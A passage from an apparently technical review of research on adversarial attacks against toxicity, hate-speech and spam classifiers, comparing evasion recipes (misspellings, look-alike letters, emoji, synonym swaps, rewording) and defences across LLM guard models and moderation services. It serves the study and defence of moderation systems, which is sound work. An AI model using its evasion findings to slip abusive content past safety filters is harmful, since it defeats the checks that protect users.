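For *TaeBench*, Zhu and colleagues ran 20 variants of ToxicTrap and the same five general attacks against three classifiers like those in the ToxicTrap experiments, producing 936,742 altered posts. Removing duplicates left 475,248, and filtering with a grammar checker and a classifier for natural-sounding text left 401,782. Zhu and colleagues then kept the 264,672 that two language models both classified as still toxic.

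People checked samples of 200 posts at each stage. They judged 88.5% of the raw posts toxic and 79.6% natural, compared with 94.2% and 86.0% of the final posts. With samples this small, the true shares could differ by several points. If the 94.2% figure is accurate, about 15,000 posts in the final collection are no longer toxic, though they are still included as attacks that a classifier should catch.

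The filter may also have removed some of the most relevant attacks. A post is excluded if its disguise fools either of the two judging models, so the collection favours posts that other classifiers can recognise. The guidelines for naturalness cover whether someone seems to have replaced characters on purpose to hide the meaning, which many evaders do. The naturalness filter removed about 2% of the remaining comments but 32% of the remaining tweets.

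Zhu and colleagues then trained DistilBERT and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, on Jigsaw's comments with and without these adversarial examples. With the examples, DistilBERT missed 15% of attacks instead of 75%, and Detoxify missed 23% instead of 54%. F1 on ordinary comments fell by about one point for both. Filtering the attacks made them a fairer test but hardly improved their value as training data. After training on an equally large sample of unfiltered attacks, DistilBERT missed 17% and Detoxify 23%.

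This was a static test, and only the posts were new, because the same 25 recipes had produced the training and test examples. Each stored example had fooled one of the three original classifiers. If DistilBERT's starting figure of 75% came from one of those classifiers, part of the improvement would come just from replacing the model that the attacks had targeted. Si and colleagues found this effect when they changed only the random seed.

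Detoxify avoids that problem because it was not one of the attacked models, but its starting miss rate of 54% comes from a copy that Zhu and colleagues had trained further on ordinary Jigsaw comments. Before any retraining, the published version missed 36% of the same collection, on comments and tweets alike. A site already using Detoxify would therefore see its missed attacks fall from 36% to 23%, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 54%.

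### False positives on altered benign posts

Zhu and colleagues tested the reverse attack, which the ToxicTrap experiments left out. They used the 25 recipes to alter benign posts until a classifier labeled them toxic, and kept 4,193 examples after filtering. In the Jigsaw part of the collection, the training data contained 1,510 of these altered benign posts and 197,734 altered toxic ones.

| Classifier | Adversarial examples in training | Attacks missed | Altered benign posts flagged |
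|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| DistilBERT | Toxic only | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| DistilBERT | Toxic and benign, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify | None | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Detoxify | Toxic only | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Detoxify | Toxic and benign, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on altered toxic posts alone made both classifiers flag many more altered benign posts, as one would expect if they had partly learned to treat alteration as a sign of abuse. Adding altered benign posts, repeated until they matched the toxic ones in number, reversed most or all of this increase with almost no loss of resistance to the attacks. Adding the 1,510 altered benign posts without repeating them helped much less, and Detoxify still flagged 20.6% of altered benign posts.

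Detoxify's false positive rates probably come from a set of only 126 altered benign tweets, although the caption says they come from the Jigsaw test set. The Jigsaw set has 1,575 altered benign comments, and no whole number out of 1,575 gives 23.02% or 3.97%. Counts out of 126 do match the reported rates, with 2 tweets flagged before adversarial training, 29 after it and 5 with balanced data. Elsewhere in the same paper, the published version of Detoxify flagged 81% of the altered benign comments but only 2% of the altered benign tweets, which also suggests that the rates describe tweets. The rise and fall in false positives are too large to be chance, even with so few tweets. The missed attacks in the same rows may come from tweets as well.

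DistilBERT's rates do fit the 1,575 comments. They are high even without adversarial training, partly because the recipes selected comments that could fool models of the same design. Balanced training brought the rate slightly below its starting point, but DistilBERT still flagged more than half of the altered benign comments.

### Stored attacks on moderation tools

Zhu and colleagues also tested four moderation tools on their stored attacks, without retraining the tools. NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that adds checks to chatbots, used GPT-3.5 as its judge. The figures below are for Jigsaw comments.

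| Tool | Unaltered toxic comments missed | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered benign comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Not reported | 8.9% | 60.3% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest attacks, but it also flagged 60% of the altered benign comments, so part of its apparent resistance comes from its tendency to flag comments in general. Llama Guard tends not to flag comments, and it missed 44% of the toxic ones even before they were altered, probably in part because its policy covers categories of harm and not ordinary rudeness.

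OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer altered comments than unaltered ones, but this may reflect which comments were counted rather than any effect of the alterations. The unaltered figure covers all toxic comments in the test set, while the altered comments all began as posts that a small classifier had caught, which are likely to be the more blatant ones. The comparison is fairer on tweets, because the small classifier had caught nearly all of them. There, the service missed 25% of the unaltered posts and 36% of the altered ones, which suggests that attacks on a small local model carry over weakly to a commercial service.

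Attackers who search for new attacks against a classifier succeed far more often than those who reuse stored ones. *HateBench* (2025) compared the two approaches on 120 hateful posts written by language models. With TextFooler, one of the five general recipes, attackers who could query Perspective repeatedly succeeded 97% of the time. When they prepared the posts on a local imitation of Perspective and submitted each one once, they succeeded 47% of the time. The corresponding rates were 97% and 33% for OpenAI's moderation service, and 98% and 50% for TweetHate, an open classifier for tweets. A stored collection can therefore miss half or more of the successes that a new search with the same recipe would find.

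Most of the altered posts in these attacks were still abusive. In a sample of TextFooler's output, reviewers judged between 73% and 93% to be as hateful as the originals, depending on the classifier. When the attack left words for identity groups unchanged, that share rose to at least 95%, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time against Perspective and 95% against the other two. The threshold for Perspective was strict. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a later reproduction, gives it as 0.356, far below Coral's default of 0.8. *HateBench* proposes adversarial training as a defence but does not test it, so its results show only how strong the familiar recipes are.

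### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments tested other kinds of training data and larger models. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on shifted word vectors, then tested them on stored attacks that substitute words. This training involves no real edits, so the whole attack is new to the classifier. The researchers compared this method with training on examples from the attack itself.

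On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the undefended models correctly labelled almost none of the stored attacks. Training on shifted vectors raised this to 35% for BERT and 39% for RoBERTa, while training on the attack itself raised it to 45% and 59%. Neither method reduced accuracy on ordinary statements. Training on shifted vectors therefore provided perhaps two thirds to three quarters as much resistance as training on the attack. Some of that resistance may be illusory, because the test was static and did not include an undefended copy trained with a new seed for comparison.

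The results on Jigsaw comments are better, at 43% and 69%, but they provide little evidence about evasion. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked 7,400 toxic and benign comments, trying to get each one misclassified. Only 583 of the comments were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026, so at least 88% of the stored examples must be benign comments turned into false positives. For RoBERTa, the share is at least 76%.

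Resistance also varied sharply between training passes. RoBERTa labelled 69% of the stored attacks correctly after one pass through the Jigsaw data but only 12% after a second, while its accuracy on ordinary comments fell only from 94.9% to 93.5%. BERT fell from 43% to 11% on the attacks between its third and fourth passes, with an even smaller change in ordinary accuracy. The headline figures come from whichever of ten passes did best against the attack. A developer preparing for an unknown attack cannot choose a pass that way, and accuracy on ordinary comments would barely reflect the drop in resistance.

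Training directly on the word-substitution attack lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments from 94.5% to 83.6%. A model that called every comment benign would have scored 92%. Even if the retrained model missed every toxic comment, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the benign ones.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2, a guard model with eight billion parameters, but did not retrain it. New attacks run against it on ToxiGen statements succeeded 80.5% of the time, while stored attacks made against the smaller models succeeded at most 15% of the time. A static test using only those stored attacks would have made Llama Guard 2 look much more resistant than it was.

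In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) retrained two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. They used a language model to reword each text in several ways and trained the guard models to give all versions similar scores. They then tested the models on four styles absent from training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. The models had already trained on rewritten text, but the instructions used to produce these rewrites were new. ToxicTrap was likewise a new attack recipe that used known edits.

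The measure is the share of texts whose label changes under at least one rewording. Among texts rated confidently unsafe, this share fell in all six models. It fell from 58% to 37% for the larger Llama Guard, but only from 20% to 17% for the larger Granite Guardian. Among texts rated confidently safe, it rose in three of the six models, including the larger Granite Guardian, from 19% to 27%. These three models therefore labeled more harmless texts unsafe after rewording, which resembles the false positives in *TaeBench*.

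The percentages before and after training may describe different sets of texts, because the models' own scores determine which texts count as confidently safe or unsafe. The language model that checked whether rewordings kept their meaning was unreliable. On a standard benchmark, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning, although a stricter confidence cut-off could raise that share. Nobody searched for rewordings that would fool the retrained models, and Pinneri and Louizos say their method addresses natural variation in language, not deliberate attacks.

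In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write indirect insults in Chinese and used smaller models to disguise them, for instance with words that sound alike. Seven classifiers, including commercial services and large language models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, missed an average of 69% of these insults. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the insults and on ordinary benign posts. It averaged 91.97% accuracy on five public data sets, compared with 90.83% when trained on a mixture of those sets.

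The public test posts were new to the classifier, but the attack's generator had learned from other posts in the same five data sets. The gain was also uneven. On CNTP, a data set built around disguised toxic posts, the model trained on machine-made attacks scored 94.5%, while the model trained on the mixture scored 98.5% and a model trained only on ToxiCN, another of the five sets, scored 96.5%. Kang and colleagues did not rerun their attack on the retrained classifier.

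## Experiments that hold out a whole kind of edit

In the ToxicTrap experiment, the new attack combined misspellings, look-alike characters and synonyms, all of which were already in the classifier's training data. A harder test leaves a whole kind of edit out of training and then attacks with it. In such tests, defences built on synonyms have given some protection against misspellings but none against rewritten sentences. A spam filter trained on inserted letters and invisible characters still missed a fifth of messages with look-alike letters.

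### Disguised words and added words

Kurita and colleagues attacked toxicity classifiers with a program that disguised insulting words by scrambling their letters, swapping in look-alike characters or substituting a similarly spelled word. The program also copied harmless phrases from the post to its end, so that the insults made up a smaller share of the text. It never queried the classifiers, because users of a real site rarely see a classifier's scores. Instead, it used a list of 50,000 words that a simple model had associated with toxicity in a large public set of comments.

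Together, the two alterations cut the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that BERT caught from 91% to 60%, and of offensive tweets from 72% to 34%. Ten people rated the toxicity of 200 comments in original or altered form, with no statistically significant drop for the altered ones.

Training on similarly altered posts helped, but it made the classifiers worse on ordinary text. Since a developer cannot know which words an attacker will disguise, Kurita and colleagues also trained a model to undo the disguise. A program altered 70% of the words in ordinary sentences and hid some others, and the model learned to predict the original words from the remaining letters and the surrounding text. It needs the surrounding text because "duck" can be a bird or a disguised profanity. The toxicity classifier then used this model's internal representation of each word. The developer still needs to know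 what kinds of character changes to expect.

This denoising model was trained to repair disguised words but not on text with added words, so the experiment is also an early test of whether robustness to one kind of edit carries over to another. The model beat several strong alternatives on disguised words but remained vulnerable to added harmless phrases. BERT had different weaknesses, and combining the two models kept the advantages of both.

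### Attacks on characters, words and sentences

Chai and colleagues ran four attacks on three data sets: 998 online comments labelled for hate speech, 6,425 tweets that journalists had classified as rumours or non-rumours, and 10,319 sentences from a white supremacist forum. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters. TFAdjusted replaces influential words with synonyms. TREPAT asks a language model to rephrase parts of a post and then tries combinations of the changes. ExplainDrive estimates which words matter most to the classifier and alters them at several levels of the text.

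The training data for their adversarially trained BERT included examples from the first three attacks, so only ExplainDrive was new to the model. The table gives attack success rates on the rumour data for this model and three other defences.

| Defence | DeepWordBug (characters) | TFAdjusted (synonyms) | TREPAT (rewriting) | ExplainDrive (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
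| Adversarial training on three attacks | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Training that moves synonyms' vectors together | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.3% | 64.5% |
| SAFER, a vote over copies with random synonyms | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Training on shifted word vectors | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |

Adversarial training lowered the success rates of the three familiar attacks by only 4 to 10 points, and that of the new attack, ExplainDrive, by 12. The training achieved little even against the attacks it had used, so the weak result is not a failure to transfer. ExplainDrive also alters characters and words, and the model had seen both kinds of edit in training, so it was more a new recipe than a new kind of edit.

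The training looks much weaker here than in the ToxicTrap experiment, perhaps partly because Chai and colleagues count successes differently. They attacked both harmful and benign posts and averaged the two success rates. Bespalov and colleagues attacked only toxic posts, so their classifier could lower the success rate just by labelling more posts toxic. In an average over both classes, the extra false positives would cancel much of that gain. Rumours are also an imperfect substitute for abuse, because whether a tweet is a rumour depends on facts outside its wording.

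The two defences based on synonyms give a better test of resistance to new kinds of edit. Both lowered the success rate of the character attack, DeepWordBug, by roughly 10 to 14 points, about as much as they did for the synonym attack, TFAdjusted. Neither helped against the rewriting attack, TREPAT, which succeeded slightly more often than against an undefended BERT. DeepWordBug and TFAdjusted both alter individual words, so a classifier that relies less on any single word should resist both, whereas TREPAT can change whole phrases. Against ExplainDrive, the synonym defences did about as well as adversarial training on three attacks, although they had used no adversarial examples from any of these attacks.

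These rates may still overstate how well the defences work. Chai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the details of the detector, but their formulas refer to a single altered copy of the test posts for each attack. If every detector was tested on the same copy, the attacks were not adapted to each defended model, and a new search for edits that fool those models could succeed more often.

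### Rephrasing posts and combining detectors

Chai and colleagues propose having a language model reword a post several times, then averaging the detector's scores over the original and the rewordings. Most of the rewordings should lack the wording that fooled the detector, so the defence does not depend on recognising the edit.

The language model is Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, an open model chosen because many of the more advanced models refuse to process harmful text. Its instructions include a warning that the text may contain misspellings, substituted synonyms or rephrased sentences, so the defence uses some knowledge of the likely edits.

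Using several detectors raises the lower bound that Chai and colleagues prove for the chance of a correct label. With N rewordings and M detectors, the chance is at least

1 − (σ₁² + … + σ_M²) / ((N + 1)M²δ²)

where σ₁² to σ_M² are the variances of the detectors' scores and δ is the distance between their average expected score and the threshold. With five rewordings, standard deviations of 0.3 and δ = 0.2, one detector guarantees 62.5% and five guarantee 92.5%.

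The improvement depends on the doubtful assumptions behind the single-detector bound and also on the detectors making independent errors. Chai and colleagues themselves cite evidence against independence from an earlier text classification experiment, in which adversarial examples written to fool one type of neural network also fooled a BERT classifier 90.2% of the time.

On the rumour data, the defence still did much better than adversarial training of a single BERT model. The five detectors were BERT and four related language models.

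| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewording, BERT | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Several rewordings, BERT | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five adversarially trained detectors, no rewording | 24.2% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Several rewordings, five detectors | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

The worst case was 32% with one detector and 20% with five, compared with 75% for the undefended BERT. With one detector, a single rewording accounts for most of the improvement. Averaging over more rewordings lowered the success of three attacks a little further but raised that of TREPAT, which also works by rephrasing.

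Combining detectors had a large effect even without rewording. The worst case was 63% for one adversarially trained BERT and 27% for a majority vote of five adversarially trained detectors. If the altered posts came from attacks on BERT alone, part of this difference is an artefact, because nobody had searched for weaknesses in the other four.

The defence also worked on hate speech, though less well. Against an undefended BERT, the four attacks succeeded on 65%, 54%, 51% and 68% of the hate speech data, in the table's order. One rewording reduced these rates to 30%, 35%, 37% and 40%. With several rewordings and five detectors, the worst case was 26%. These figures come from only 100 test comments, so one comment can change a rate by about a percentage point. On the forum sentences, the worst case fell from 71% to 31%.

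### Known and new attacks compared

In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues added adversarial training to the rewording and the five detectors. They altered each training post with one of the first three attacks, chosen at random. Another neural network learned how much weight to give each detector's score for each rewording. They tested the system on the three attacks used in training and on ExplainDrive, again using the rumour data.

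| System | Known attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors and rewording, no adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Five detectors and rewording, adversarially trained | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| BERT alone and rewording, adversarially trained | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| XLNet alone and rewording, adversarially trained | 13.6% | 23.1% |

The new attack, ExplainDrive, succeeded more often than the three known ones, but it was also stronger to begin with. Against an undefended BERT, it succeeded 75% of the time, while the others averaged 53%. A fairer comparison is how much adversarial training reduced each rate. With five detectors, it removed about 22% of the successes of both the known attacks and the new one. The benefit carried over fully to the new attack, but it was only about three percentage points, and rewording and voting had already stopped most attacks.

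With a single detector, less of the benefit seems to have carried over to the new attack. In the first experiment, which used BERT with rewording but without the second experiment's training, the three attacks later used as known ones succeeded 16%, 16% and 23% of the time, and ExplainDrive succeeded 32% of the time. Against the adversarially trained version, the rates were 15% for the known attacks and 31% for ExplainDrive. As far as the two experiments are comparable, the additional training lowered the success rate by nearly four points for the known attacks and about one point for the new one.

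Running the system takes far more computation than running a single classifier. With five rewordings and five detectors, each post requires a language model to write five new versions and the detectors to produce thirty scores. Chai and colleagues consider this practical. They also found that adding either rewordings or detectors increased resistance, so a site could choose how much computation to use.

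### Word substitutions and attention heads

Training on shifted word vectors doesn't show the classifier any real edits. It gave almost no protection in the experiments on rumours, but did better against word substitutions in tests by Furniturewala and Zubiaga, who also tried a defence that needs no retraining.

This defence switches off attention heads, the units that pass information between the words of a text. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 each. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off each head in turn and measured the loss on texts that had fooled the classifier. If the loss fell, the head had contributed to the error. They then switched off the two heads that had contributed most. The table shows accuracy on altered texts, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

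| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% (94.9%) | 0.0% (94.5%) | 0.2% (82.3%) | 0.0% (86.2%) |
| Two heads off | 66.0% (94.7%) | 73.1% (93.9%) | 29.1% (81.4%) | 29.8% (85.5%) |
| Training on shifted vectors | 42.7% (95.0%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 38.7% (86.9%) |
| Training on word substitutions | 65.8% (88.7%) | 59.1% (83.6%) | 45.3% (82.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

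The best defence differs between the data sets. On Jigsaw comments, switching off two heads matched or beat both kinds of training and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point, while training on word substitutions lowered it by 6 to 11 points. On ToxiGen statements, training on substitutions was clearly best and did not reduce ordinary accuracy, and switching off heads was worst. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the reversal to the models' structure. Much of a Jigsaw classifier's decision depends on one head, so switching it off has a large effect, whereas a ToxiGen classifier's decision depends on many heads.

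However, most of the altered Jigsaw comments are benign, and the researchers' further tests suggest that switching off heads on this dataset does almost nothing to stop toxic comments from evading detection. Switching off two heads raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 87 points when 10% of the altered texts were toxic, but by only 10 points when 90% were. The gain fell almost linearly between those points, and extending the line to 100% toxic gives a gain of about zero. BERT's gain fell similarly, from 67 points to 7.

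Switching off the heads also made the classifiers miss ordinary abuse. On a set of unaltered Jigsaw comments that was 90% toxic, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 37 points and BERT's by 19. This loss of accuracy looked negligible in the main comparison because only 8% of the comments there were toxic. In effect, the method made the Jigsaw classifiers label more comments benign, which corrects false positives but lets abuse through.

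ToxiGen is therefore more informative about evasion. About 45% of RoBERTa's altered ToxiGen statements were toxic, and the gain from switching off heads on this data set grew from 27 to 38 points as the toxic share rose from 10% to 90%. Both kinds of training still did better overall than switching off heads.

The collapse in resistance during training on shifted vectors also occurred only on Jigsaw. On ToxiGen, BERT stayed between 31% and 35% on altered texts throughout ten passes, and RoBERTa improved from 23% to 39% by the ninth. Furniturewala and Zubiaga think the collapse happened because the training made the classifier rely too heavily on the dominant head, but they did not check this by repeating the training with the head switched off. Most of the altered Jigsaw comments are benign, so the collapse mainly means that the classifiers went back to flagging harmless comments.

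Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran no new attack on the defended models, so a fresh search might find substitutions that work with the two heads switched off. They did check whether the choice of heads depended on particular texts, and heads identified on half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one point. But both halves came from the same attack, and no test used misspellings, look-alike characters or rewritten sentences.

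They also applied the method to Llama Guard 2. Switching off one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on altered ToxiGen statements from 3% to 41%. They did not measure whether this lowered accuracy on ordinary statements, an important omission given the losses on Jigsaw.

### A spam filter trained on two edits

A study of spam text messages separates the edits used in training from those used in testing more clearly. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) altered a tenth of the spam in their training data with two edits, inserted letters and invisible characters. They added these altered messages to the ordinary training data, trained BERT on both, and tested it on seven other edits. For comparison, they trained one BERT model without altered messages and another on all nine edits. The table shows the share of spam each model caught.

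| Edit in the test | No altered messages | Trained on two edits | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Inserted letters (one of the two) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (one of the two) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
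| Similar words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reversed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that resistance transfers almost completely to similar edits but much less to edits that work differently. The clearest failure is on look-alike letters. When training left them out, 20% of messages using them still got through, compared with 0.5% after training on all nine edits. Reversing the display order matters less in practice because it relies on hidden characters that the phone's messaging app corrupted before sending.

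The evidence for nearly complete transfer to similar edits is weaker than it looks, because BERT already caught 94% to 97% of those messages without adversarial training and had little room to improve. The largest improvement on any held-out edit was on look-alike letters, the most difficult edit, where the detection rate rose by 38 points. That is two thirds of the improvement from training on all nine edits, and the remaining gap is large enough for a spammer to use.

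The grouping of the edits also affects the conclusion. Salman and colleagues treat word replacement as similar to letter insertion, although replacing a word changes the vocabulary and inserting a letter changes the spelling. They put look-alike letters in a different group from both training edits because a look-alike comes from another alphabet. Yet invisible characters and look-alikes both change a message's underlying code without changing how it looks, so another researcher might have expected transfer between them. BERT caught 95% of messages with invisible characters before any adversarial training, so training on such messages may have taught it little about unfamiliar characters.

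The attacks were mild. They changed at most one character in each of a limited set of common spam words, and the test reused stored messages instead of searching for new weaknesses in each model. The test set had only 300 spam messages, so a difference of one percentage point is only three messages. All the altered training messages were spam, so training rewards treating alteration itself as a sign of spam.

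Salman and colleagues also combined the BERT model trained on two edits with two simpler classifiers, fastText and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. When a single vote was enough to flag a message, the combination caught about 90% of messages with look-alike letters. With a majority vote, it caught only 49%, far fewer than BERT alone, because fastText alone caught only a third. Voting worked better for Chai and colleagues, whose five detectors were more evenly matched. Under the single-vote rule, a false positive from any classifier is also enough to flag a message. The LSTM alone wrongly flagged 2.9% of ordinary messages, about ten times as many as BERT without adversarial training.

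## Training on adversarial posts written by people

The automatic attacks above alter existing posts. A person who wants to fool a toxicity classifier can also write a new post, with no insult in it to misspell or replace. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of such posts and trained classifiers on them. These classifiers do better against posts that people write later, but one of them, whose training data contained few emoji, misclassified more than 60% of posts with emoji. No published study seems to have tested automatic attacks such as TextFooler on a toxicity classifier trained this way. The nearest evidence, from a different language task, is discouraging.

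### How people write posts to fool a model

An annotator types a post into a web page, along with the label it should have, and immediately sees whether the current model gives it the same label. Other annotators check the label, and experts settle disagreements. The researchers then retrain the model with the new posts added, and in the next round annotators try to fool the retrained model. Posts that failed to fool the model also stay in the training data.

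Researchers call this model-in-the-loop data collection. Dinan and colleagues used it on toxic comments in 2019, and several later projects ran on Dynabench, a platform built for the method. According to *Dynaboard* (2021), Dynabench also scores hate speech models on posts collected this way.

Unlike a program that swaps words or letters, people can be ironic, ask rhetorical questions, or praise a group and then take the praise back. "Accountants are lovely people, as long as they live somewhere else" contains no hostile word, so a classifier has to interpret the whole sentence. People can also write harmless posts that look abusive, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it. These posts produce false positives. The main collections contain roughly as many harmless posts as hateful ones.

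### Four rounds against a hate speech classifier

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with RoBERTa, trained on 468,928 posts from eleven existing data sets. Twenty trained annotators then produced 41,255 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. In the first round they wrote whatever they liked. In the second they worked from a list of tricks, including rhetorical questions, hostile praise and deliberate misspellings. In the last two they took inspiration from hateful posts they found online. From the second round on, half the entries were edited copies of other entries, changed just enough to reverse the correct label.

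| Round | Entries | Entries that fooled the model | Hateful entries that did | Harmless entries that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's text reverses the last two columns, but only the order used here fits the number of entries in the first round.

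The overall rate halved, and Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the models became harder to trick. But after the second round, all the improvement came from harmless posts. Hateful posts fooled the models 30% of the time in the second round and 32% in the fourth. For threats, the rate stayed at about 18% throughout. The models may have improved more than these rates show, because the annotators gained experience and wrote more subtle hostility, which may have made the later posts harder. Subtle hostility fooled the models 46% of the time over the three rounds with data on it.

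The first round is not quite comparable with the others because the later rates include label-reversing edits, which annotators made without seeing the model's response.

The fooling rates come from re-attacks, because people wrote each round of posts to fool a newly retrained model. Vidgen and colleagues also ran static tests on posts set aside from each round. Annotators who had written none of the training data wrote about half of these posts. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

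| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data sets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round doubled the score on first-round posts but did not improve scores on posts from the third and fourth. Adding the second round raised the scores on each of those later rounds by 14 points, though the model had not trained on either. The second round was the first to include prompted tricks and label-reversing edits. The later test sets also contain such edits, so part of the gain may come from training on posts in the same format.

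### HateCheck and its spelling tests

Test posts from the same project share its instructions and many of its annotators, so Vidgen and colleagues also used a separate test suite, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). Its designers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short posts. Eighteen tests each cover one type of hateful post, such as threats or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as replies condemning a hateful remark. The designers made most posts by filling templates with the names of seven groups, so users can also compare a classifier's results across those groups.

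The starting model's accuracy on HateCheck was 60%, and the model trained on three rounds reached 95%. The latter correctly labelled 95% of hateful posts and 93% of harmless ones. The model trained on only the first round caught 91% of hateful posts but flagged a third of the harmless ones, more than the starting model had. Perspective, the best of the four models that Röttger and colleagues tested, scored 77% overall and flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

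Five of the tests contain misspelled hateful statements, 760 posts in total. The misspellings swap or drop letters, remove spaces between words, add spaces between letters, or replace letters with digits and symbols. Perspective caught 76% of these posts, and two BERT models caught 57% and 47%. Vidgen and colleagues show their models' results on individual tests only in a chart, but a minimum for the misspelled posts follows from the overall result. Their last model missed about 5% of HateCheck's 2,563 hateful posts, or roughly 130. Even if all of those were misspelled, it would have caught more than 80% of the 760.

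The model had seen these kinds of misspellings before, though, because the second round's list of tricks included swapped characters, stretched words and spaces between letters. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the tricks on the list exploit weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests, so the suite may not be truly independent. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they found 21 matches between the two data sets. They also stress that a high score shows only the absence of particular weaknesses.

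### Hate expressed with emoji

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the rounds in *Hatemoji* with emoji, which had been rare in the earlier training data. They started with a model based on DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, trained on the same existing data sets and all four rounds of text. Ten annotators then tried to fool it with posts containing at least one emoji. More than 60% of their posts succeeded, compared with 28% in the last round of text and 55% in the first. Training on four rounds of human-written text had therefore given little protection against attacks that used emoji.

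One round of retraining on about 2,000 emoji posts lowered the fooling rate by 24 percentage points, to a little under 40%. Another round lowered it by one more point. On stored emoji posts, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after the first round and then stayed at about 0.76. On text-only posts, F1 remained between 0.84 and 0.85.

The starting score of 0.49 is probably too low, because some of the stored posts came from the round against that model. Kirk and colleagues also built a test suite of 3,930 simple posts without a model in the loop, on which accuracy rose from 78% to 88% after one round and then levelled off at 87%.

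The text-trained model caught nearly all hateful posts when words named the group, but only 33% when an emoji replaced the group's name. It caught 3% when emoji replaced both the name and the threat or insult. After training on emoji posts, the models caught 83% of posts where an emoji replaced only the name and between 70% and 79% of those where emoji replaced both.

The text-trained model seemed to cope well with an unfamiliar edit, in which an emoji replaced only a violent verb, partly because it tended to produce false positives. It also flagged 58% of posts in which a supportive emoji replaced the violent one. Kirk and colleagues infer that the model had overfitted to the names of groups and was ignoring the emoji.

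Training on emoji lowered that false positive rate from 58% to between 23% and 27%. But the first two emoji-trained models still flagged more than half of plain, emoji-free statements of the form "My new manager is [name of a protected group]".

### A German collection with four sources of posts

Annotators run out of ideas for fooling a model. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tried to solve this by giving their annotators different material in each round. They produced GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 posts, 42% of them hateful.

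In the first round, annotators wrote posts freely, and 41% of their posts fooled the model. In the second, they mainly checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English posts that the German model had mislabelled. In the third, the model classified a million sentences from newspapers, and annotators checked those it had flagged most confidently. Nearly all of these were harmless. In the fourth, annotators edited difficult posts to reverse the correct label.

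Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 from 0.62 to 0.82 on GAHD's own test posts. On the German part of *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts the suite to ten languages, accuracy rose from 77% to 89%. Most of that gain came from classifying harmless posts correctly, because the starting model had flagged almost two thirds of neutral statements that mentioned a protected group.

Goldzycher and colleagues also added 800 posts from one round at a time to the ordinary training data, so the spelling tests can be compared with false positives. The table shows accuracy on each test.

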